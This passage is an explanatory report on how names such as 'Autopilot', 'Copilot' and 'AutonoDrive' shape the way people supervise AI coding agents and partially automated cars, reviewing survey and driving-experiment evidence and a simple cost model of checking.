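# How product names and autonomy levels affect the way people supervise AI agents

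## How could a name change the way people supervise an AI agent?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as files, email or a web browser. Companies sell agents as assistants, copilots, autopilots and employees. Agents still make mistakes, so somebody usually has to supervise them, which means watching, checking, approving, correcting or stopping what they do. The wording a company chooses for its product may be one of the many things that affect how closely people supervise it.

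The word "agent" is a poor guide to what a product does. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition and compared those of two leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and tool use. "Assistant" sounds more modest but can mean the same thing, so a buyer cannot tell from that name alone what a product may do unasked. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), for example, defines advanced assistants as artificial agents that plan and execute sequences of actions for a user.

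GitHub Copilot is a coding agent that programmers use inside Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's program for writing software. A programmer types a request, such as to repair a failing test. The agent reads the project's files, edits some of them, runs commands on the computer, reads the results and edits again. A command can delete the wrong folder, and an edit can make the test pass while breaking something else. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes settings that determine which actions the programmer must approve first. Under "Manual permissions", common read-only commands run immediately, but risky ones, such as those that delete files, wait for the programmer's approval. Under "Assisted permissions", a second AI model judges each action and refers only those it does not approve to the programmer. "Allow all" runs everything without confirmation. "Autopilot" does the same,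 and also retries after errors and automatically answers questions that would otherwise halt the work. Settings that let an agent act without asking the user to approve each action are generally called auto-approve.

### Product names, mode names, autonomy levels and standard labels

"Copilot" is a product name, the name under which a company sells a system. "Autopilot" in Visual Studio Code is a mode name, the name of a setting within a product that controls how much the system may do without asking. The same word can be used either way. Tesla, for example, sells a driving system called Autopilot.

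Mode names change quickly. In its notes on the March 2026 releases, GitHub (2026) listed three permission levels: Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. Microsoft's documentation now uses the names given above, and Autopilot has moved to a different menu, except in an older version of the agent software that Microsoft is retiring. One setting can also have several names at once. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) uses "bypass permissions", "auto-approve" and "yolo mode" for skipping prompts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the mode that stops before most edits and commands is called "Manual" on screen and "default" in the settings file. Despite the name "default", recent versions start most interactive sessions in a different mode, "auto", where a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

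An autonomy level is a step on a published scale of how a person and a system divide tasks and control. Researchers have proposed several scales for AI agents, but the best known comes from cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), written by an association of engineers, has six levels:

| Level and official name | What the system does while engaged | What the person has to do |
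|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drive |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road, supervise and intervene |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving under set conditions | Stay ready to take over, without supervising |
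| 4, High Driving Automation | Does all the driving under set conditions and brings the car to safety if something fails | Nothing |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | The same, wherever a typically skilled person could drive | Nothing |

For supervision, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer itself for an hour, but the driver must supervise it the whole time.

The levels describe the roles that the manufacturer's design and instructions give to the driver and the system, though they are easy to misread as grades of quality. Nobody can determine a feature's level just by observing how the car performs. SAE International points out that a driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip.

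A standard label is a description that means the same thing on every product it covers. An autonomy level can serve as one if every seller shows it to buyers, but someone still has to choose the wording. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, calls Level 2 "Additional Driver Assistance", while SAE International calls it "Partial Driving Automation". NHTSA also sums up the driver's role in Levels 0 to 2 as "You drive, you monitor". The two names for Level 2 describe the same division of work, but NHTSA's emphasizes the driver and SAE's emphasizes the machine.

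### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or mechanical, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both beliefs and feelings shape this attitude. Reliance is acting on a system's output, such as by accepting an agent's edit or leaving the agent to work alone. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

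Overreliance means relying on a system when its real error rate does not justify doing so. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called this misuse and warned that it can lead to failures of monitoring. The opposite fault, which they called disuse, is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

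Calibration is the match between how reliable a person thinks a system is and how reliable it is. People can trust a system too little as well as too much, so somebody who checks every line from a nearly faultless agent is as badly calibrated as somebody who checks nothing from an error-prone one. In Lee and See's terms, trust has high "functional specificity" when it follows the abilities of particular functions and modes, and low specificity when one level of trust covers the whole system. A product name can easily lead people to trust every mode equally, because "Copilot" covers both a session in which the programmer approves each risky command and a session in which the programmer approves none.

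### From a name to a missed error

A product's name may affect supervision by shaping what people expect of the product before they have used it. Lee and See write that people often place a stranger or a machine in a category and trust it as they trust the category. For example, people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. Calling software an "employee" or "autopilot" might similarly give it some of the trust that comes with a role.

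Older experiments in Lee and See's review show that words can change how people trust and respond to automated systems. Operators who read a description of a control system's purpose began with high trust in that purpose. In another experiment, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the slowing. That gossip was a claim about reliability, however, and a product name is usually vaguer. A Visual Studio Magazine (2026) reviewer who tried the new Autopilot mode found it "natural to assume" from the name that the feature was impressively autonomous, then judged the reality to be more modest. This is one journalist's reaction, useful mainly as an example of how a name can create an expectation.

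Expectations could then affect which permission level the user picks before work starts and how carefully they check the agent's work, both while it runs and afterwards. The choice of permissions may matter more than it seems to, because the user makes it once, perhaps on a first impression, and it then governs every action in the session. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* describes Bypass Approvals as "stepping back from step-by-step oversight". Users who step back can still check the work later. For example, Anthropic recommends a Claude Code mode that accepts file edits automatically for people who would rather review the changes together afterwards.

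The last link, between checking and catching errors, is weaker than one might hope. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent drew up a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and mistakes in execution, but it did not calibrate their trust. The researchers suspect that plausible but wrong plans misled participants. In some tasks, people who edited the plan made it worse.

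A name affects supervision only if every step in this chain occurs. A programmer may expect a lot from "Autopilot" and still have to approve commands, because GitHub lets a company's administrators prevent all staff from bypassing prompts. If a name raises expectations and the product meets them, less checking is the right response.

### When a check is worth its cost

A small calculation shows how a mistaken expectation turns into a loss. Let *e* be the chance that an action contains an error, *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of a check, mostly the user's time. A check pays when

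*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Checking an agent's action is worthwhile when the loss that an average check prevents is greater than the cost of the check. As an invented example, suppose an agent gets 5% of its actions wrong, a check finds 60% of errors, an uncaught error costs $100 and a check costs $1. Each check then prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × $100 = $3 of loss, so the user should check. Now suppose the product's name leads the user to believe that the error rate is 1%. The same check appears to prevent only $0.60 of loss, so a sensible user skips it, even though the actual error rate is still 5%.

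A modest name can cause the opposite mistake, too much checking. If an agent called a "basic helper" errs 1% of the time but its name leads the user to assume 5%, the user spends $1 on each check to save an average of $0.60. The table gives the average cost of each combination over 100 actions, including checks and uncaught errors, and assumes that caught errors cost nothing to fix.

| Real error rate | Rate the user believes | What the user does | Cost per 100 actions |
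|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Checks | $300 |
| 5% | 1% | Does not check | $500 |
| 1% | 1% | Does not check | $100 |
| 1% | 5% | Checks | $140 |

With these numbers, the flattering name leads to $200 of waste and the modest one to $40. The size of the gap depends on the figures chosen, but it would be larger where a single error can wipe out a database.

In this example, the formula makes checking worthwhile whenever the error rate is above a threshold of about 1.7%, which is *c* divided by *d* × *L*. A name that lowers a user's estimate of the error rate from 5% to 2% should not change whether the user checks, but a smaller drop from 2% to 1.5% could end the checking altogether. Surveys of users' beliefs therefore cannot show by themselves whether supervision has changed.

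Names might also affect *d*, the chance of finding an error. A user who trusts the agent may keep clicking "approve" but read less of what is on the screen, and a record of approvals would not show the difference. If *d* drops from 60% to 20%, a check on the 5% agent prevents $1 of loss, which is what the check costs.

Hardly anyone does this arithmetic. Lee and See note that even expert decision makers seldom calculate consciously, and that trust depends heavily on categories and feelings. The formula helps judge whether a person's checking suits the agent, but it doesn't describe how the person decides what to check.

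### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers can look for a name's effect at several stages, from what people believe about an agent to whether they catch its errors. They can ask people how many of the agent's next hundred edits they expect to be wrong, and whether they intend to turn on Allow all for a project with real customers. They can record people's behaviour, such as which mode they choose, how often they reject an action or where they look while driving. They can also plant errors and count how many of them people catch. Lee and See borrow the first part of this sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who hold that beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions and, if circumstances permit, intentions to behaviour.

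These measures can give sharply different results. In one study that Lee and See review, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but were then more likely to leave the automated aids unused. In another study, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to detect complacency about automation would have been expected to catch fewer of its failures, but in one condition they caught 53.4%, against 18.7% for people who scored low. The number of errors people catch is the best evidence about safety, but it is also the most laborious to collect, because the researcher has to know where all the errors are.

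Even with good measurements, it is hard to isolate the effect of a name. Visual Studio Code's Autopilot differs from Manual permissions in behavior as well as name, so if people supervise it less, the missing prompts may explain the whole difference. Microsoft also shows a warning the first time somebody selects Autopilot, which could make people supervise it more. People encounter a product name together with the product's advertising and reputation, and those who choose a mode called Autopilot may have been less inclined to check from the start. The effect of a name may also depend on experience. Lee and See report that a person's general readiness to trust matters most while a situation is still ambiguous and less as a relationship goes on. If names work in a similar way, their effects will be larger among newcomers than among people in their second year with the same tool.

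The cleanest test would be to give randomly assigned groups the same system under different names and change nothing else. Visual Studio Code already has two names for one feature, since typing either "/yolo" or "/autoApprove" bypasses approvals for a session. Researchers would still need to assign the commands at random. Comparing existing users of each command would reveal little, because people who chose different commands may also differ in other ways.

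## What do drivers infer from a name such as Autopilot?

Car makers have sold the same kind of driving system under very different names, so researchers can study what people infer from the name alone. All of these systems are partial driving automation (SAE Level 2), which means the driver has to supervise throughout. A programmer whose agent works without asking is in a similar position, because the machine does most of the work but the person still has to notice when it goes wrong.

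Much of the evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization funded by car insurers. The IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) lists five Level 2 systems then on the market: Tesla's Autopilot, Audi and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus and Nissan's ProPilot Assist. All five required an attentive driver, and none could reliably manage lane-keeping and speed in every situation.

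### What people thought they could safely do

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reported a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers, which the IIHS ran in October and November 2018. Interviewers gave each person two of the five names, picked at random, and asked which behaviours would be safe while the system was operating. They did not mention the manufacturer or describe what the system did. About 800 people answered for each name. Teoh's slides for *Driving Automation Research Program* (2019) give the percentage who thought each behaviour safe:

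| Behaviour | Autopilot | ProPilot Assist | Super Cruise | Driving Assistant Plus | Traffic Jam Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with a passenger | 68% | 60% | 64% | 65% | 61% |
| Adjusting the stereo | 58% | 55% | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| Hands off the steering wheel | 48% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Foot not near the pedals | 37% | 30% | 37% | 25% | 25% |
| Looking at scenery | 36% | 32% | 29% | 31% | 25% |
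| Talking on a cellphone | 34% | 26% | 26% | 27% | 22% |
| Texting | 16% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Reading | 8% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Watching a video | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Using a laptop or tablet | 7% | 4% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Taking a nap | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Nearly half of the people who heard "Autopilot" thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or fewer for every other name. The smallest gap between Autopilot and another name was 15 points. With 800 answers per name, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points on this question. Autopilot also had the highest percentage for every other behaviour, although Super Cruise tied with it, after rounding, on keeping a foot away from the pedals. The other four names differed less from one another.

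More than nine in ten people who heard the name "Autopilot" did not call the most dangerous behaviours (reading, watching a video or napping) safe, so the name did not convince the typical driver that the car could drive unsupervised. But it roughly doubled the small minority who did call them safe. Even a small minority matters, because a driver who sleeps on a public road endangers other people as well.

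The differences between names are more informative than the percentages themselves, because some respondents may have applied a very strict idea of safety. About a third did not call it safe even to talk with a passenger, which drivers do every day in ordinary cars. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across the five names. The survey cannot show whether "Autopilot" raised expectations or the other names lowered them, because every group heard a commercial name rather than a neutral description.

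Someone who went by the names alone would also have been too relaxed with Autopilot and, if anything, too careful with Super Cruise. With Autopilot, 48% thought it safe to let go of the wheel, but IIHS president David Harkey pointed out that Tesla's manual described its steering as a "hands-on feature". Only 27% thought it safe with Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel. Super Cruise used a camera to check that drivers were looking ahead, and Cadillac's television commercials showed them clapping along to a song, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*.

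### Which words make the difference?

An earlier online survey may help explain Super Cruise's results. In *What's in a Name*, Abraham and colleagues (2017) found that people expected less automation from driver assistance systems with "Cruise" in their names. Drivers have long known cruise control as a device that holds a speed while they steer. This may be why people were as willing to move their feet away from the pedals with Super Cruise as with Autopilot, but much less willing to let go of the wheel.

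Abraham and colleagues found a different problem with "Assist", which left people confused about whether the system was assisting the driver or the driver was assisting the system. Drivers who think they are only helping the car might reasonably wait for the car to prompt them. The word also doesn't reliably make people cautious. In Teoh's survey, the two names containing "Assist" had the lowest and second-highest shares of respondents who thought they could take their hands off the wheel. The IIHS later wrote that "ProPILOT Assist" suggests an assistance feature rather than a replacement for the driver, but a third of Teoh's respondents thought they could let go of the wheel with it. Perhaps "Pilot" outweighed "Assist", or perhaps "Traffic Jam" made the other system sound limited to slow traffic. The survey can't show which word made the difference, because its five names differ in several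 words at once.

In *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation* (Nees, 2018), an online sample of drivers rated 13 terms on a scale from 1 (the human driver is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is entirely responsible). They gave separate ratings for steering, for accelerating and braking, and for monitoring. The monitoring score is the most useful for judging supervision, because a driver can correctly believe that a Level 2 car does the steering but should still give it a 1 for monitoring.

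In several cases, the drivers' ratings did not match a term's technical definition or what the cars could do. Nees called the findings exploratory, and one difficulty is that "responsible" can be read in two ways. NHTSA describes the driver at Level 2 as "fully responsible for driving the vehicle" even while the system is assisting, and on that reading the right answer for every task is 1. But someone who thinks the question is about whether the driver or the system turns the wheel could give steering a 6 and understand the system just as well.

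Other surveys found widespread confusion but did not isolate the effect of names. AAA Northeast's *Automated Driving Terminology Causes Driver Confusion* reports that 40% of Americans believed partially automated systems, with names such as Autopilot, ProPILOT and Pilot Assist, could drive a car by themselves. In J.D. Power's *2022 U.S. Mobility*, 56% of respondents classified driver assistance already on sale as fully automated self-driving technology. People who said they knew "nothing at all" about automated vehicles were better at defining a self-driving vehicle than people who claimed to know more. Confusion this widespread probably has several causes, including advertising and news coverage, and better names might remove only part of it.

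### Does an aircraft autopilot need a pilot?

Tesla mainly defends the name by arguing that "autopilot" has never meant a machine that works unsupervised. When German authorities asked the company to drop the word in October 2016, it replied that aerospace had used the term for decades for a system working "under the direct supervision of a human pilot". Electrek's *Tesla is being pressured by Germany and California DMV* (2016) printed the statement next to similar guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which tells pilots that they "must maintain vigilance over the system" while the autopilot flies. Tesla gave the same answer whenever the subject came up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Germany tells Tesla to stop using 'Autopilot' in its sales pitch* (2016).

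This is correct about aviation, but drivers act on what the word means to them, which may not be what it means to pilots. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, seems to have cared about everyday associations too. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* reports an early interview in which he preferred "autopilot" because "self-driving" sounds as though the car will "do something you don't want it to do", whereas an autopilot is "a good thing to have in planes".

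Accounts of what the public thinks happens in a cockpit seem to conflict. The aviation researchers Stephen Rice and Scott Winter report in *As Aviation Becomes Automated, Passengers Still Want Human Pilots* (Undark, 2019) that people tend to think pilots fly by hand much more than they do. The average pilot of a Boeing or Airbus airliner does so for only three to six minutes per flight. In a Salon column (2010), an airline pilot complained of the opposite myth, that planes fly themselves and pilots are merely a backup. The column is one pilot's impression, while Rice and Winter draw on surveys. Both could be partly right, because people may underestimate how often the autopilot is on and also assume that the pilot has little to do once it is.

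*From Fear to Trust* (Wynns and Amir, 2024) came closer to measuring that second belief. In two online experiments with 2,431 people in total, participants who imagined an airliner landing at night in fog felt less safe if they read that an autopilot was in use. In another experiment, with 1,208 people, participants who read about a human and an autopilot working as a team felt safer than those who read only about an autopilot. Wynns and Amir attribute this to less worry that the pilot was not paying attention. So when nobody explains the arrangement, at least some people seem to assume that a pilot using an autopilot is inattentive, which is nearly the opposite of the meaning Tesla relies on.

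In the same experiments, the word "autopilot" made participants uneasy about a landing, although it made Teoh's respondents more willing to let go of a steering wheel. The comparisons differ, since the passengers were comparing a machine with a professional pilot, while the drivers were hearing one of several names for a car feature. People can also believe that a machine does nearly everything and still dislike the idea.

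Teoh's figures allow a more direct test of Tesla's defence. The FAA says that an autopilot relieves the pilot of moving the flight controls by hand, so people who understood the word as pilots do might well think it safe to take their hands off the wheel. They would not be more willing to text or sleep, because a pilot has to stay vigilant. The aviation meaning can therefore explain the survey's largest gap, which concerned hands-off driving. It can't explain why 16% thought texting was safe with Autopilot, against 9% or 10% with the other names, or why twice as many thought napping was safe. Even when understood correctly, the aviation meaning would have misled Tesla drivers about the steering wheel, which Tesla's manual required them to hold.

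Aircraft pilots also supervise under conditions that drivers do not share. MIT AgeLab's *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* (2018) lists what supervising automation demands in a changing environment, including expertise in the system, sustained attention and practice in manual control. Pilots train for this and can still fail at it. When the airspeed sensors failed on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched itself off, and the crew did not work out what was happening before the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, as Rice and Winter recount in Undark. Tesla took the name Autopilot from aviation, where supervisors are trained, and used it for a system whose drivers may have no preparation beyond reading a manual.

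Tesla also argued that its own customers understood the name. In a survey it commissioned of owners in Germany, 98% said they knew that the driver must maintain control at all times, Fortune (2016) reported. Buyers do learn things that people answering a telephone survey have not been told. But the result is weak evidence about supervision, because the expected answer is obvious and an owner can know the rule without following it. Tesla's case did not persuade the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which announced in December 2025 its finding that the company had used "autopilot" misleadingly in marketing (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*).

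### From a telephone answer to the driver's seat

When the IIHS published Teoh's results, Tesla objected that the respondents did not represent Tesla owners or people with experience of Autopilot, and added that anyone opposed to "Autopilot" should presumably oppose "Automobile" too. In making that comparison, Tesla ignored the measured difference between names, but its complaint about the sample is fair. Only 9% to 20% of respondents reported having any crash-avoidance technology, and fewer had driven a car with a Level 2 system available (Sumagaysay 2019, *Study*). An IIHS spokesman replied that the survey was meant to find out what the names suggested to the general public. It is good evidence about first impressions, such as those of someone renting a Tesla for the first time, but not about the views of people who have driven one for years.

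Respondents may also have been reacting to what they already knew about Tesla. Interviewers did not mention the company, but Autopilot had been in the news since a fatal crash in 2016, and many people must have recognized the name. Their answers could partly reflect Tesla's reputation for advanced technology, or wariness caused by news of crashes. An invented name would avoid this problem. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of information on consumer understanding of a partially automated driving system* used one in a study of 90 drivers on real roads.

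Real drivers have manuals, dashboards and their own experience to correct a first impression, and Teoh's respondents said they would consult a variety of sources. These may not fully correct it. In a study the IIHS published alongside Teoh's, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes-Benz with a Level 2 system. Most of those without training struggled to tell from the display when the car had stopped centering itself in its lane. Many of those who received a short orientation could tell, but often could not explain why.

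Even drivers who understand what Autopilot can do may not pay attention. The Motor Report's *Elon Musk defends "autopilot", says another name would be "idiotic"* quotes Musk telling an interviewer that people who misuse Autopilot do so "not because they're new to it and don't understand it". Musk had an interest in saying so, but Sumagaysay reports that the family of the driver who died in 2016 also said he knew his car was not autonomous. If drivers like him stop watching the road because the system has worked well for months, a more modest name may do little to change that.

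## Does a different name change how people drive?

Teoh surveyed people by telephone, but Jeremiah Singer and James Jenness studied actual driving in an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity partly funded by US motor clubs. They had 90 people drive the same car with the same partial driving automation. Half learned about the system as AutonoDrive and half as DriveAssist.

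### One car under two names

The car was a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, but the researchers covered the logos and never mentioned the brand. Participants were 20 to 70 years old, lived around Washington, DC, and had never driven a car with a Level 2 system. The researchers randomly assigned each person a name for the system and one of three kinds of training: a glossy printed guide, a video of about seven minutes, or a ride in which a researcher demonstrated the system on a freeway. This made six groups of 15.

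The training differed in much more than the name. The DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials stressed what the system could do and how much effort it saved:

| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan | The future of driving is "hands-free" | The future of driving is "self-driving" |
| Description | "a driver assistance technology" | "a hands-free and feet-free autonomous driving technology" |
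| Reliability | "does not work reliably in all conditions" | "works reliably under most limited-access highway conditions" |
| Driver in the pictures | Hands in lap, near the wheel | Hands behind head, smiling |
| Researcher giving the demonstration | Neutral, hands cautiously in lap | Exuberant, hands dramatically in the air |

According to the researchers, neither version was false or left out important safety information. This is a generous description of the AutonoDrive materials, because a Level 2 system is not self-driving. The DriveAssist guide also told drivers not to use a hand-held device, an instruction missing from the matching AutonoDrive passage. But both versions told drivers to pay attention and be ready to take over, and both explained that the system detected only vehicles in front.

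After the training, participants filled in a questionnaire and then drove about 31 miles on a quiet freeway, using the system as much as they felt comfortable with. A researcher sat beside them, and cameras filmed their hands and feet. The researchers analysed four two-minute stretches of the drive. They counted a driver's hands as away from the wheel only if neither was touching it or hovering within about three inches, ready to grab it.

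| Share of time | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Hands away from the wheel, first stretch | 61% | 81% |
| Hands away from the wheel, all four stretches | 77% | 88% |
| Feet away from the pedals, all four stretches | 54% | 70% |

If the two versions had the same effect, gaps this large would each occur by chance less than 3% of the time. The gap in how often drivers had their hands away from the wheel was 20 points in the first stretch, which began within about a mile of drivers switching the system on. All four stretches were equally long, so the averages imply that over the other three, hands were away from the wheel roughly 90% of the time with AutonoDrive and 82% with DriveAssist, a gap of about eight points.

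The type of training also affected how often people kept their feet away from the pedals. Those who had seen the live demonstration did so 79% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had read the guide and 49% for those who had watched the video. This 30-point range is wider than the 16-point gap between AutonoDrive and DriveAssist. Riding beside somebody who calmly let the car drive for several miles may have been more persuasive than any wording. For hands, the differences between types of training were small enough to be due to chance.

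### Knowing the rule but overrating the car

After the training, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that drivers could take their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals but had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. The two groups therefore understood the rule equally well, but they differed in how much they expected the car to do for them.

The questionnaire asked whether the system would avoid a collision in eight situations if the driver did nothing. Participants answered these questions before the drive and again afterwards. They also answered questions about whether the system could control the car in various conditions, such as on a tight curve. The table gives the percentage who thought the system probably or definitely would cope:

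| Situation | DriveAssist, before → after | AutonoDrive, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| A car alongside starts moving into your lane | 4% → 18% | 42% → 49% |
| A slower vehicle cuts in, leaving a very small gap | 40% → 71% | 67% → 82% |
| A slower motorcycle is ahead in your lane | 53% → 76% | 82% → 80% |
| A construction worker is standing in your lane | 16% → 20% | 27% → 29% |
| The set speed is too fast for a tight curve | 27% → 62% | 56% → 67% |

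Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident about all eight possible collisions. But the two groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked how much they trusted the system to maintain its lane and speed, so a general question about trust would not have revealed the difference.

After the drive, the groups differed significantly on only three of the eight collisions, mostly because the DriveAssist group had become more confident. Its confidence rose significantly for five of the eight, while the answers of the AutonoDrive group, which had heard the more flattering description, did not change significantly for any. Both groups also became more likely to believe that the car would slow down for a tight curve, which the system was not designed to do.

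The researchers suggest that a pleasant drive gave people a good impression of the system as a whole. On a quiet road in dry weather, they rarely met a situation that could prove them wrong. The AutonoDrive group also still held some mistaken beliefs after the drive. Only 44% of them knew that the system could not detect vehicles to the sides, compared with 84% of the DriveAssist group.

The groups also differed in what they said they would do. Before the drive, 65% of the AutonoDrive group said they would be more willing to eat at the wheel with the system than without it, compared with 27% of the DriveAssist group. For calls on a hand-held phone, the figures were 45% and 13%. The missing warning about hand-held devices could explain part of the difference for calls, but it probably doesn't explain the difference for eating. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to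 text, to drive while drowsy or to drive after three alcoholic drinks.

### When the car gave back the wheel

The experiment included only one planned test of the drivers' readiness. Near the far end of the route, the system reached the edge of the area where it worked and switched off without advance notice. It beeped and flashed a red light on the steering wheel. The researchers measured how long drivers took to grasp the wheel and treated anything over four seconds as too slow.

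Reactions slower than four seconds were not significantly more common in the AutonoDrive group (p = .22, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five). The gap was larger at five seconds, with 23% of the AutonoDrive group taking longer than that, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety lists the five-second result among the key findings on its website, without mentioning that the four-second test found no significant effect. The analysis included only 76 drivers, so the percentages represent roughly nine people and two people. The five-second difference is a reason to run a larger study, but not good evidence that the name or the training slowed anyone down.

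The test could also have missed a real effect. The researchers left out anyone who already had a hand on the wheel when the alert sounded. Those drivers were the best prepared, and more of them were probably in the DriveAssist group, which kept its hands closer to the wheel. The researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take over, which shortened their reaction times, and some drivers may have been waiting for the instruction. Others had an unplanned handover earlier in the drive, possibly because of sun glare, so the planned one surprised them less.

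Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, so a driver with both hands in their lap was following the instructions. Extra time away from the wheel shows confidence in the system, but it isn't misuse. The experiment found a change in what drivers did with their hands and feet, but it did not establish that supervision got worse, because the researchers did not report how much either group watched the road.

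It is also impossible to tell how much the name contributed, because the name, the wording, the pictures and the presenter's manner all changed together. Changing only the name would probably have a smaller effect. In the journal version, *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, Singer, Tefft and colleagues (2024) conclude that training that plays up a system's capabilities and plays down its limitations can make people overconfident. They do not draw a separate conclusion about names.

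After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the technology sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Yet the AutonoDrive group overestimated the system more. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety report suggests that branding may influence people even when they recognize that it is misleading. This is possible, but the group figures don't show that the same people criticized the name and overestimated the system. The 42% who criticized the name may have had fairly accurate beliefs, while the others had inflated ones.

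### Can an introduction cause a crash?

In a driving simulator experiment in Germany, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave 40 people an introduction meant either to raise or to lower their trust in a Level 3 car, which needs no supervision until it asks the driver to take over. The people given the introduction meant to raise trust spent less time looking at the road and more time on another task. When they had to avoid an obstacle, they took over more than a second later on average than the other group. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did.

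However, both groups' introductions included practice at taking over. Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022) point out in *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance* that the high-trust group practised on an empty road, while the low-trust group practised in a critical situation that resembled the later test. The six crashes may therefore have had as much to do with lack of practice as with too much trust.

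Souders and colleagues ran a simulator experiment that avoided this problem. All 134 participants practised the same takeover and watched a video about a Level 3 system, which was the same for everyone except for its ending. One ending reminded drivers to watch for hazards and be ready to take over, and the other listed benefits that more advanced automation might bring in the future. Neither the participants nor the experimenter who dealt with them knew who had seen which ending.

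The two groups did not differ significantly in how they watched the road or how they took over. Three collisions occurred, two of them in the group that had received the reminder. The only clear difference was that people who had heard about future benefits increasingly said they were familiar with such systems.

This result doesn't prove that descriptions are harmless. The researchers acknowledge that the videos differed only subtly, and they had told everyone that their pay would depend partly on driving safely, which may have made both groups careful. But changing a product's name is also subtle, so changing the last part of a video is arguably closer to it than Körber and colleagues' combination of video, text and practice was. However, people may see a product's name every time they use it, while they hear the end of a video only once.

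### Does experience correct a false description?

If drivers soon learn what a system can do, a misleading name or description might matter only for the first few trips. Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested this with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead but does not steer. They gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of the system. One was accurate, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then used the same system to drive the same 56 km of simulated highway three times over six weeks.

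The three groups' understanding moved towards the accurate description as they gained experience. The doctoral thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* reports that people who had not heard about the problems lost trust in the system over the three drives and did not regain it. Trust grew steadily among those who had received the accurate description, even though they met the same problems. A seller who hides a product's faults may therefore gain some trust at first but end up with less than an honest seller.

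The descriptions also affected behaviour. Participants worked on a visual task while driving, and the researchers recorded how often they completed it. People with the accurate description did less of the task in situations the system might not handle. People who had not heard about the problems began to cut back only after they saw the system fail, and in a real car that first failure could be a crash.

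These findings differ from those of the AAA Foundation's experiment, where confidence rose after the drive even when it was unjustified. This is probably because the simulated drives included the failures that the idealized description had left out, so participants could discover them. The drivers near Washington spent about half an hour on an easy road, where most of the system's limits never came up.

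A small study on real roads supports this explanation. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control. All read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. They also tended to forget the limitations they had read about but not experienced.

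Experience corrects people's beliefs about common failures better than their beliefs about rare ones. This is also a problem for AI agents. If a coding agent deletes the wrong folder once in a thousand sessions, most of its users will never have seen it happen, and they may have forgotten a warning they read on the first day by the time it does.

### What owners say about their own cars

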